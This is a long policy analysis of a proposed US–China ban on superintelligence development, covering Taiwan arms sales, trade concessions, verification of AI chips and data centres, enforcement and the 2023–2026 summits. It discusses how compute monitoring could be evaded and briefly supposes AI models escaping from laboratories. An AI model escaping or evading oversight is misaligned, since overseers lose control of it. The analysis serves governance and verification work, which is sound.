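In 2026, Beijing has repeatedly called for the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan, according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*. It has also asked the United States to say that it opposes Taiwanese independence, not merely that it doesn't support it. Xi told Trump in Beijing in May that Taiwan was "the most important issue" between them and that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", WXXI News' *China's leader warns Trump* (2026) reports. In Shenzhen, Xi asked Washington to do the "right thing" on Taiwan. At the same meeting, he called for cooperation to keep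 AI under human control, but he did not publicly tie that cooperation to Taiwan.

Some commentators guess that Beijing would demand concessions on Taiwan in exchange for an AI deal. There is no public record of Chinese officials making that demand.

Washington's statements have been less consistent. In December 2025, Trump approved $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan, the largest sale ever. He then held up a second package worth about $14 billion. After the May summit, he called it a good "bargaining chip" that he was keeping in "abeyance". The White House left Taiwan out of its published summary of that summit, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. In September, Perdue said Trump had not changed Taiwan policy (The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*). Xinhua reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support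 Taiwanese independence. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* notes that this is the longstanding American position, which stops short of what Beijing wants.

Trump has therefore treated the Taiwan arms package as a bargaining chip, though he has not publicly tied it to AI. Before the September summit, some American politicians urged him to approve the package to put pressure on Beijing, but observers thought this would be a miscalculation, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026).

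Beijing would greatly value a delay in arms sales, and Washington could easily arrange one in stages. Ronan Fu of Academia Sinica, a research institute in Taipei, already expects that the $14 billion package might go ahead in parts. But a delay would mostly hurt Taiwan, which would not take part in the negotiation. The package includes Patriot missiles and an air-defence radar system, and Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, says the island urgently needs them, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*. If China broke the ban, the US president could release the weapons, but Taiwan would already have gone years without them.

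Trump could slow arms sales to Taiwan for a while, but he probably couldn't promise Beijing that they would end. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires the United States to provide Taiwan with the means to defend itself. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the Reagan administration told Beijing that it would gradually reduce arms sales, but it privately assured Taipei that it had set no date for ending them. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations says in The Straits Times' *Greater pressure to speed up arms sales to Taiwan possible after midterms* that Congress might now write that assurance and five others into law.

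Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips makes a concession on arms sales still riskier. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of companies in the chip supply chain to keep track of new AI chips. If a poorly armed Taiwan tempted Beijing to attack, the war could destroy the factories or leave them under Chinese control. If China controlled them, it might gain the chips it needed to win a renewed race. That risk would give the United States less reason to sign the ban. The MIRI draft's limits on new AI chips would also affect Taiwan's industry directly, so Taipei has a strong claim to take part in those negotiations whatever happens to the arms sales.

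Someone convinced that ASI would kill everyone could reply that a ban would benefit Taiwan's people too, and that delaying a few missiles would be a small sacrifice. This is a serious argument, but it would justify almost any demand, and a government known to accept it could expect more demands. The Taiwanese government says that only the island's people can decide its future. The United States can decide which weapons to sell, but it has no right to bargain away their right to make that choice.

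A better approach would be to keep Taiwan out of the bargain, so that neither government has to change its position on the island. Because China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan, the two governments could agree beforehand that inspections would continue during any dispute about it.

### What China could offer

China could have to make most of the concessions. In the worked example, China has to compensate the United States if both governments agree that China is likely to lose and put the danger at 2%.

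China could stop releasing the weights of its best models, which would make them harder for terrorists and small states to get. But Washington should be careful about offering concessions in return, because China may do this anyway. MacCarthy writes that Beijing is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed because its leaders fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. Closing the models would also hurt American businesses. MacCarthy cites an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky that Chinese open models account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. He would rather test open models for dangerous capabilities and have the websites that host them refuse any that fail.

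China could start releasing weights again if the United States broke the ban, but neither country could recall models already released. Chinese developers might object to a limit on releases, and so might developing countries that rely on free models. Under a full ban, the concession would add little, since nobody could legally train much better models to release.

Assured supplies of rare earths would be more valuable. According to the American account of the May summit, China agreed to address shortages of these minerals and restrictions on the equipment for processing them (Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products*). To count as a concession in exchange for a ban, a new promise would have to go further, for instance with supply contracts of ten years or more. China could stop deliveries if the United States cheated, which would give Washington another reason to comply. Washington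 would prefer a large stockpile on American soil, but each shipment would make a later cutoff less effective. China's commerce ministry might object to giving up its best means of retaliation.

Purchases of American goods are the concession Trump asks for most openly. In Shenzhen, he told Xi that he wanted him "to do some more for our farmers". William Yang of the International Crisis Group said before the May summit that China could "easily absorb" the cost of such purchases. China could easily make them in stages or stop them, but they have worked badly. The White House says China agreed to buy at least $17 billion of farm goods a year, but China had not confirmed the figure when Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared the two sides' accounts. The Business Times reports that purchases of farm goods other than soybeans are heading for a seven-year low in 2026.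 Beijing says it wants the tariff cuts first. Even if China bought everything the White House says it agreed to, the purchases would not reassure Washington that China was not building ASI.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that foreign inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the more technical methods they discuss need years of research. One promising method would slow the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code, so China would have less reason to fear losing its secrets.

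A ban would require inspections in both countries anyway, so China's concession would be to accept them first. It could start by admitting American inspectors to Huawei's site at Horinger, whose chips at full speed could perform 10²⁴ floating-point operations in about three and a half hours. Commercial data centres elsewhere could follow, with military sites last. China could expel the inspectors if the United States cheated, but they would still know what they had seen. China's army and security services would probably resist every stage.

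In the most promising exchange, China would accept early inspection in return for an equal vote and an earlier halt by American companies. Each of these concessions serves the ban itself, and neither government has already promised any of them in the trade truce. Tariff cuts and mineral supplies could be added later to reward compliance, and either side could stop them. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

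| Concession | Value to receiver | Cost to giver | Can the giver reverse it? | In stages? | Who might block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From the United States** | | | | | |
| Lower tariffs | Moderate | Low to moderate | Yes, perhaps slowly | Yes, by product | Protected industries, Congress |
| Blacklist removals | Moderate to high | Depends on the firm | Yes, but firms keep past purchases | Yes, by firm | Congress |
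| Use of models on US servers | Low | Low | Yes, within hours | Yes | Chinese regulators, Congress |
| Copies of model weights | High | High | No | Older models first | US developers, Congress |
| Equal vote or veto | High | Moderate | Only by leaving | Yes | Senate, countries without a veto |
| Earlier or stricter US limits | High | High | Yes, but not the lost time | Yes | AI companies, investors |
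| Fewer arms for Taiwan | Very high | High, mostly to Taiwan | Only partly | Yes | Congress |
| **From China** | | | | | |
| Fewer open-weight releases | Low under a full ban | Low to moderate | Yes | Yes, by capability | Chinese developers |
| Assured rare earths | High | Moderate, in lost leverage | Yes, except stockpiles | Yes | Commerce ministry |
| Purchases | Low, except politically | Low | Yes | Yes | Few |
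| Early inspection | Very high | High | Yes, but not what inspectors learn | Yes, by site | Army, security services |

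## Could each side trust the other to keep a ban?

Rival governments can trust each other with a ban, even without goodwill, if each expects the other to comply because cheating would probably fail or bring a heavy penalty. The worked example assumed compliance. If the United States instead sees a 20% chance that China would cheat and win, the ban is worth −20 to it. If it also puts the danger of racing at 5%, racing is worth −12, so it would rather race. At that level of danger, it would refuse the ban if it put the chance of losing to a Chinese cheat anywhere above 12%.

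### Why governments fear inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors would see more than they need to check compliance. They find the usual explanation for failed arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked.

In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. A deal can hold only if inspections are likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but don't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But if they also reveal that state's weaknesses, it may not be able to safely allow the access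 needed to catch cheating.

Iraq is their clearest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but his officials kept obstructing inspectors' visits to his palaces and to the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

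The United States and the Soviet Union eventually found a way around the problem. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting any missile site at any time, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed closely inspecting a single factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two countries signed a treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

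An ASI ban would need something like the missile sensor for data centres, chip stocks and researchers. Data centres are difficult to inspect because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma of arms control, since states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing the civilian ones. Inspectors might also see model weights, customers' data or military work. Slowing the connections between groups of chips comes closest to a solution like the sensor, because inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

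A full count of a country's chips would reveal its total computing power, which its government might want to keep secret. Britain resisted arms inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". China might likewise not want Washington to know exactly how few chips it has, or how it obtained the smuggled ones.

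Interviewing researchers carries the greatest risk, because they can tell a foreign interviewer about much more than compliance, and the interviewer can try to recruit them. When an American promised that inspectors would not spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese" (Fearon 1998, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*).

### What inspectors could check now

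Besides the visits and chip counts that could begin at once, Scher and Thiergart describe less intrusive methods that would take longer. Chips that report their own location are at least two years away, because a government might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the chip's location. A tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to confirm what the chips had done, but only in a data centre that both governments trusted with the code.

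New chips are easier to track than hidden ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies hidden chips as the weakest point in verification. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s because of its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. But if a government hides its work, outsiders can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

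Even the smaller sites matter, because 1,000 H100s running at full speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. A site with 10,000 could perform almost five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. This would miss the chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

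Research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including resident auditors, search warrants, lie detectors and rewards for whistleblowers. About half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed fewer than eight H100 chips, and no known technique could reliably find every cluster that small. But ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate of the number who matter is tens of thousands, though AI systems may soon do much of their work and are easier to copy and hide than people.

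| What inspectors would check | Available now | Main weakness | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at declared sites | Visits, counts, cameras | Access to every site | Total computing power |
| Use of those chips | Reading code on site | Gentler methods need more work | Model designs, military projects |
| New chips | Monitoring at factories | Doesn't cover chips already sold | Manufacturing secrets |
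| Hidden sites | Satellites, spies, whistleblowers | Small or disguised sites | Unrelated secret facilities |
| Forbidden research | Interviews, auditors, warrants | Small experiments | Anything a researcher knows |

Governments could try out some verification methods before they agree on a ban. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could test them for later agreements. One check would measure how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers, which gives its rough location without anyone entering the building.

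### How quickly must they catch a cheat?

Catching a violation helps only if the other country still has time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower relies heavily on learning from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up once the leader stopped. But if both sides keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project started two years in would have more computing power and need only 5.7 months.

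With less time to respond, each government has to monitor the other more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. In Gan's illustration this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the deal unworkable from the start. Joint commitments to safety research would extend the original 19 months to about 25. Even 32 months is well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop in 2035 and restart in 2040.

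The number of months depends on the payoffs Gan assumes and on computing power doubling every six months. The MIRI draft's limits on new chips would slow that growth and delay the breaking point considerably. But Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. If governments also weigh the secrets that inspectors might carry away, they could reach the breaking point sooner.

### Who would have to open up more?

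If every chip needed the same attention, inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States. Scher and Thiergart describe an extreme version of this in one of their hypothetical futures, where an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use this system to reach superintelligence and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly. The United States does little monitoring in return because China has so few chips. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

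Such a deal would protect Beijing from an American ASI without exposing much of its own system. But it would be a poor basis for a lasting ban, because a secret project would need only a small share of China's chips. Although China has few chips compared with the United States, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. A secret site with 10,000 would take 0.4% of them.

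The number of visits is also a misleading measure of intrusion. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a closed state more than an open one, especially where the army runs the sites. Journalists, courts and investors already reveal a good deal about American data centres. Washington could learn more from one surprise visit to a Chinese military base than Beijing would from a hundred routine visits to commercial sites in Virginia.

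A fair exchange might combine many routine inspections in the United States with fewer but unannounced inspections in China. American companies have more advanced models to protect, so they would still object to Chinese inspectors. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each side was complying could help both, provided neither government could plant spies in it, as the CIA did among inspectors in Iraq.

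### Why a lasting deal is harder to negotiate

Better inspections would not guarantee agreement. Fearon points out that governments have to settle on terms before they can enforce them. If they expect a deal to last, each has more to lose by cheating, because it would give up years of cooperation. But each also has more to gain from better terms, so it may hold out longer for them, which can make a deal harder to reach.

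Arms control and trade talks both fit this account. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles around 1970, satellites had made most of the monitoring possible, and the main disputes were over which weapons to count and how many to allow. In the world trade talks of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out.

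Under a ban lasting decades, an early decision about how many chips each country may keep could matter for a generation. The United States would have a reason to hold out for keeping its advantage and China for reducing it, and both would keep racing in the meantime. Delay isn't inevitable, though. In one of Fearon's examples, the two sides settle within a year about 63% of the time, even in the most wasteful version of his model. Governments also hold out less when each day without a deal does more harm relative to what they are arguing over, so leaders who thought ASI was a year away would have little reason to spend that year haggling.

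A shorter, renewable ban would lower the stakes of any one negotiation, but it would also give each side a date to prepare for. A government that expected the ban to lapse might start preparing early.

### Would China keep its word?

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market R Street Institute shortly before the May 2026 summit, advises Washington to talk but sign nothing. It cites two historical warnings. Japan accepted limits on its battleships in 1922, then left the treaty system in 1934 and built as it liked, after its former partners had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history. R Street thinks AI would be even harder to police because it has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage to measure.

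The Japanese case is weak evidence about cheating because Japan left openly, and Coe and Vaynman find that spies and newspapers could easily monitor the limits on large warships. They credit the naval treaties with restraining spending on those ships for more than a decade. Japan's exit does show that the other parties need a plan for when a member leaves. The other naval powers had years to respond because battleships took years to build, but the remaining members of an ASI ban might have months.

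The Soviet case is more worrying, but the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. The case shows that a government may break a ban that nobody checks, which is why supporters of an ASI ban want inspections. Inspectors can count chips, which partly answers R Street's point about tonnage. The Soviet case is most relevant to secret research, which needs little equipment and looks much like legal work. Neither case involves China, whose record of keeping agreements is mixed.

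A related analysis in War on the Rocks concludes that arms control is possible even when relations are tense, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. But the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. Better inspections would not answer this objection, and the history of the 1987 missile treaty gives it some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. A five-year delay would be far too long in any version of Gan's example.

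Beijing might also sign a ban in good faith but fail to make its own officials obey it. Local leaders in China have long advanced their careers by delivering growth and investment, and a successful AI company can bring both. When Beijing launched a campaign against air pollution in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. Compliance improved after the central government sent inspectors who bypassed local governments. The illegal CFC production in eastern China suggests a similar problem with local enforcement.

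A provincial government could protect a favoured laboratory in the same way, by warning it of inspections or hiding the true size of its data centre. But expensive chips from a few suppliers are easier to trace than factory smoke, and Beijing would have a strong reason to intervene if a local violation might restart an arms race. International inspectors could work with central teams, as they already do at civilian nuclear sites in China. Washington would still have to decide, perhaps within weeks, whether a violation was Beijing's policy or a local official's fraud.

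### Would the United States keep its word?

Beijing has good reason to worry about American promises too. Barack Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, and Donald Trump abandoned the deal in 2018 although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. The United States has also joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice. Obama joined it by executive agreement, while his State Department described the Iran deal as political commitments. A president can make either kind of promise without a Senate vote, and a successor can drop it just as easily.

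A formal treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Later presidents can also withdraw from a ratified treaty, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with one on missile defences. Instead of a treaty, Congress could approve a ban by ordinary majorities in both chambers, as it does with many trade agreements.

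Congress would probably have to act in any case, to criminalize forbidden training and fund inspections, and the law it passes could weaken the deal. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a surprise inspection of any site, which the inspected country has no right to refuse. But the American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse on national security grounds. China could fairly ask for an ASI ban without such an exception, but the Senate would probably insist on one.

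The political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of problem in 1988 as a two-level game. A leader bargains both with a foreign government and with the people at home who must approve the result. The two leaders can agree only on terms that both groups at home would accept. A leader whose supporters are hard to satisfy can use this to demand better terms, but if they are too hard to satisfy, no deal is possible. Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but can't get it approved or carried out. An American president who loses a Senate vote and a Chinese government that can't control its provinces would both be examples of involuntary defection.

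The test-ban talks of the early 1960s show how domestic demands can narrow an agreement. U.S. senators insisted that a ban on all nuclear tests include more inspections than Moscow would allow. In 1963, the two governments settled for a ban that permitted underground tests and that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. A similar compromise on AI might ban very large training runs but allow small-scale research. It would be easier to approve and verify, but would offer less protection against new methods that need fewer chips.

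Companies would try to influence Congress as well, because chipmakers would lose sales of new products and AI developers could not sell the models they had planned. Even if a company backs a slowdown, investors who can tolerate a few lost months may fight a halt lasting decades. Bills to tighten the chip controls could also remove concessions a president had already promised Beijing.

In a 2026 book, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can enable arms control between adversaries. Such uncertainty may help the United States and China reach a ban, but it gives Beijing little assurance that the next US president will keep it.

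### Who decides when the ban ends?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, asks supporters of a halt what would have to happen before it could end, who would decide, and what would follow if only one party thought the conditions had been met. Marginal Revolution quotes the passage in *A bilateral AI pause?*

The MIRI draft doesn't settle the conditions for lifting the ban, but its council would decide by consensus, so the ban would stay in place if members disagreed. That is the safer default if ASI might kill everyone, though it creates a conflict of interest. Once researchers had solved the safety problems, the danger would be close to zero. In the worked example, with a 70% American chance of winning, racing would then be worth +40 to the United States and −40 to China. China would therefore have a reason to deny that the conditions had been met, and the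 United States would have a reason to declare success too early. If China caught up in chips during the ban, these incentives could reverse.

A ban that expired on a fixed date would avoid an endless veto, but either government could restart development by refusing to renew it, whether or not ASI was safe. An independent scientific panel could judge the evidence instead. It would need tests that both governments had accepted in advance, but nobody yet knows how to test whether an ASI would stay under control. Both governments would also try to choose the panel's members.

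The most workable combination may be to have the panel report on the evidence, keep the ban unless both governments vote to lift it, and let either government leave after giving long notice. Inspectors would stay during the notice period, and the departing country could not resume training until that period ended. In Gan's example, a year's notice would give the other side at least as much time to prepare as a secret project would need to catch up. Agreeing beforehand to restart together and share the benefits would also reduce the incentive to lie about safety, if each government believed the other's promise.

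Ball also asks whether Washington would have to stop investors from funding chip factories and laboratories in other countries, and revoke researchers' passports so they couldn't leave. He notes that such controls are common in autocracies. The United States already restricts American investment in some Chinese AI and chip companies, so narrow financial rules would not be new. It could also punish citizens for doing banned work abroad without stopping them from travelling. These rules would be hard to enforce if other countries welcomed the work, and Ball wonders whether the agreement would therefore have to cover every country able to host large data centres.

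His worry about autocracy is harder to answer for research done at home. Scher's proposals include monitoring software on researchers' work devices and official review of some papers before publication. The Chinese government could impose such measures with little public debate, while American researchers could challenge them in court as violations of free speech and privacy. If the courts ruled the measures unconstitutional, the United States would be in breach of the ban.

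## What have the leaders' meetings produced, and what can leaders alone decide?

American and Chinese presidents have met six times since November 2023 and discussed the risks of AI in at least four of those meetings. They have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, that officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and that each side should be able to warn the other about serious AI incidents. None of these agreements limits what either country may build. But only the two leaders could authorise a ban, so their record shows how much they have agreed so far and how they tend to make deals.

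### Three years of meetings

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again on the subject before Biden left office.

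In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the promise in their published accounts. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* treats it as the forerunner of the 2026 talks on military AI. It is still the most precise joint statement on AI by the two countries' leaders, because it specifies one decision and who must make it. It was also easy to make, because the United States had already adopted the same rule and neither government offered the other any way to check compliance.

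Donald Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. They dealt with tariffs, rare earths, soybeans and fentanyl. Trump said they also discussed computer chips, though not Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chip, according to The Pulse of NH's *Trump touts short-term deal with China after Xi meeting*. He did not report any discussion of AI's dangers.

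Their Beijing summit in May 2026 was also mainly about trade. The White House announced a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment and a Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft. Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal* lists these and many smaller results, but nothing on AI. The leaders may still have discussed AI, but the White House apparently did not think any results were worth publicizing.

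AI became a formal subject in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term shortly before Xi arrived in Washington. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue took place during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi then approved what their officials had prepared.

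The White House published the result late on 25 September. It said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They would hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and said they would speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

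Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A channel used only for cyberattacks by criminals would do little about loss of control. One that obliged both governments to report a model escaping from a laboratory could give each some of the evidence of danger that might make a ban acceptable, but it would also require a government to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival.

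### Did the autumn dialogue take place?

The White House promised an exchange by November, but it was unclear what would count as one. According to The Korea Times, the promise probably referred to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

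Officials also planned a separate round of talks. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, says that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th, evidently of November, after originally agreeing to hold it in the fourth quarter. By that account, a December meeting would still be on time. It is unclear whether the meeting on the 27th took place.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

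Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

If both leaders meant this, it goes well beyond the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Beijing presented this as Xi's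 view, not as something Trump had accepted, though the same account describes a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a military commitment. Or Xi may have agreed in private to something Beijing preferred not to publish, perhaps because the Chinese army had not approved the wording. The second explanation would be more encouraging, but in either case an American negotiator could not hold China to something it has never put in writing.

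The wording would be hard to apply even if both governments published it. Bessent's phrase could cover both a commander who approves an entire operation and leaves the choice of targets to software, and one who confirms each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would monitor the other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will simply follow the machine's recommendation. The American armed forces want speed too. On 30 September, days after the Washington summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

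The published texts and the spoken claims differ on almost every item:

| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | In writing | In writing |
| Dialogue (September 2026) | In writing, as the "SI Dialogue" | In writing, as a dialogue on AI |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | In writing | Announced, scope undefined |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | In writing, as agreed by both | Continues to write "AI" |
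| Humans in major military decisions (November 2026) | Spoken, by Bessent | Absent from the readout |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Spoken, by Trump | Absent from the readout, which has Xi's call for coordination |

The American term "SI" has already caused confusion. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent's announcement of a dialogue on "SI" and defines it as "superintelligence", as if Washington and Beijing had begun negotiating over ASI. But Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that Americans had "just invented SI", which makes sense only if he meant AI that already exists. If the two governments ever discuss ASI, they will need a different term for it.

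The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day does not mention AI, according to Newsbomb's *Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί* (2026), which prints the text. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

### Does Trump want rules or not?

Two days before Xi reached the White House in September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". In Shenzhen, he rejected "globalist regulation" and, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, also opposed "anything to control or stifle SI".

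Trump then told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", as quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Back in Washington on 20 November, he said of superintelligence that the "problem is, it may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

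These statements are consistent if Trump objects mainly to rules made by international bodies and is willing to make some with Xi. A ban run by the two governments would then suit him better than one run by the United Nations. Beijing still prefers the UN. When a reporter asked whether the new dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry repeated that preference and said China was also willing to continue talks with Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

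Trump's objection to anything that would "stifle" AI is a bigger obstacle, because a ban on ASI would stop the most ambitious work of America's largest AI companies. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he also said "whoever wins SI wins". In the terms of the worked example, he still values winning very highly. His remark that the technology may be "too super" suggests he now sees some danger, but moderate regulation would be a natural response to a small danger. A leader who expected ASI to kill everyone would hardly worry about trillions of dollars.

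Trump may also have had domestic reasons to sound more cautious. KJZZ reports that technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters of both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data-centre building. These pressures could fade, or a worse incident could strengthen them.

### What can leaders do that officials cannot?

Leaders can trade concessions that fall under different ministries. In Busan, Trump cut a tariff he had imposed over fentanyl from 20% to 10% after Xi promised to help stop the flow of the drug. They settled rare earths and farm purchases at the same meeting. An official responsible for only one of these issues couldn't have offered concessions on the others. An ASI ban would need bigger trades of this kind. For instance, only Xi could make the Chinese army accept early inspections in return for an equal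 vote and an earlier American halt.

Leaders can also overrule agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Lutnick's department issued the November rule on remote access to chips, but the Treasury and the National Security Council developed it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Asked about disagreements in the cabinet, Bessent said everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions". A president seeking a ban could settle arguments between departments in the same way, though he could just as easily overrule officials who wanted one.

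Political cover may matter even more. For most of 2026, an American official who proposed joint AI rules with China would have contradicted the president, who had said that regulation would help China win. Since 20 November, the same official has been able to claim to be carrying out Trump's policy. Republicans in Congress would also find it harder to call a deal weak if Trump had made it himself.

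Chinese officials also need their leader's backing, and they usually get it from phrases he has already used. *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry described the November meeting, the first farm talks under the new board, as guided by the consensus of the two heads of state. The ministry had used almost the same words about the September trade talks. Even a vague sentence from a summit can therefore be useful. Chinese officials could cite Xi's call to keep AI under human control as permission to discuss testing or emergency alerts. That permission would not clearly extend to stopping development, so they would probably wait for Xi to say more before discussing it.

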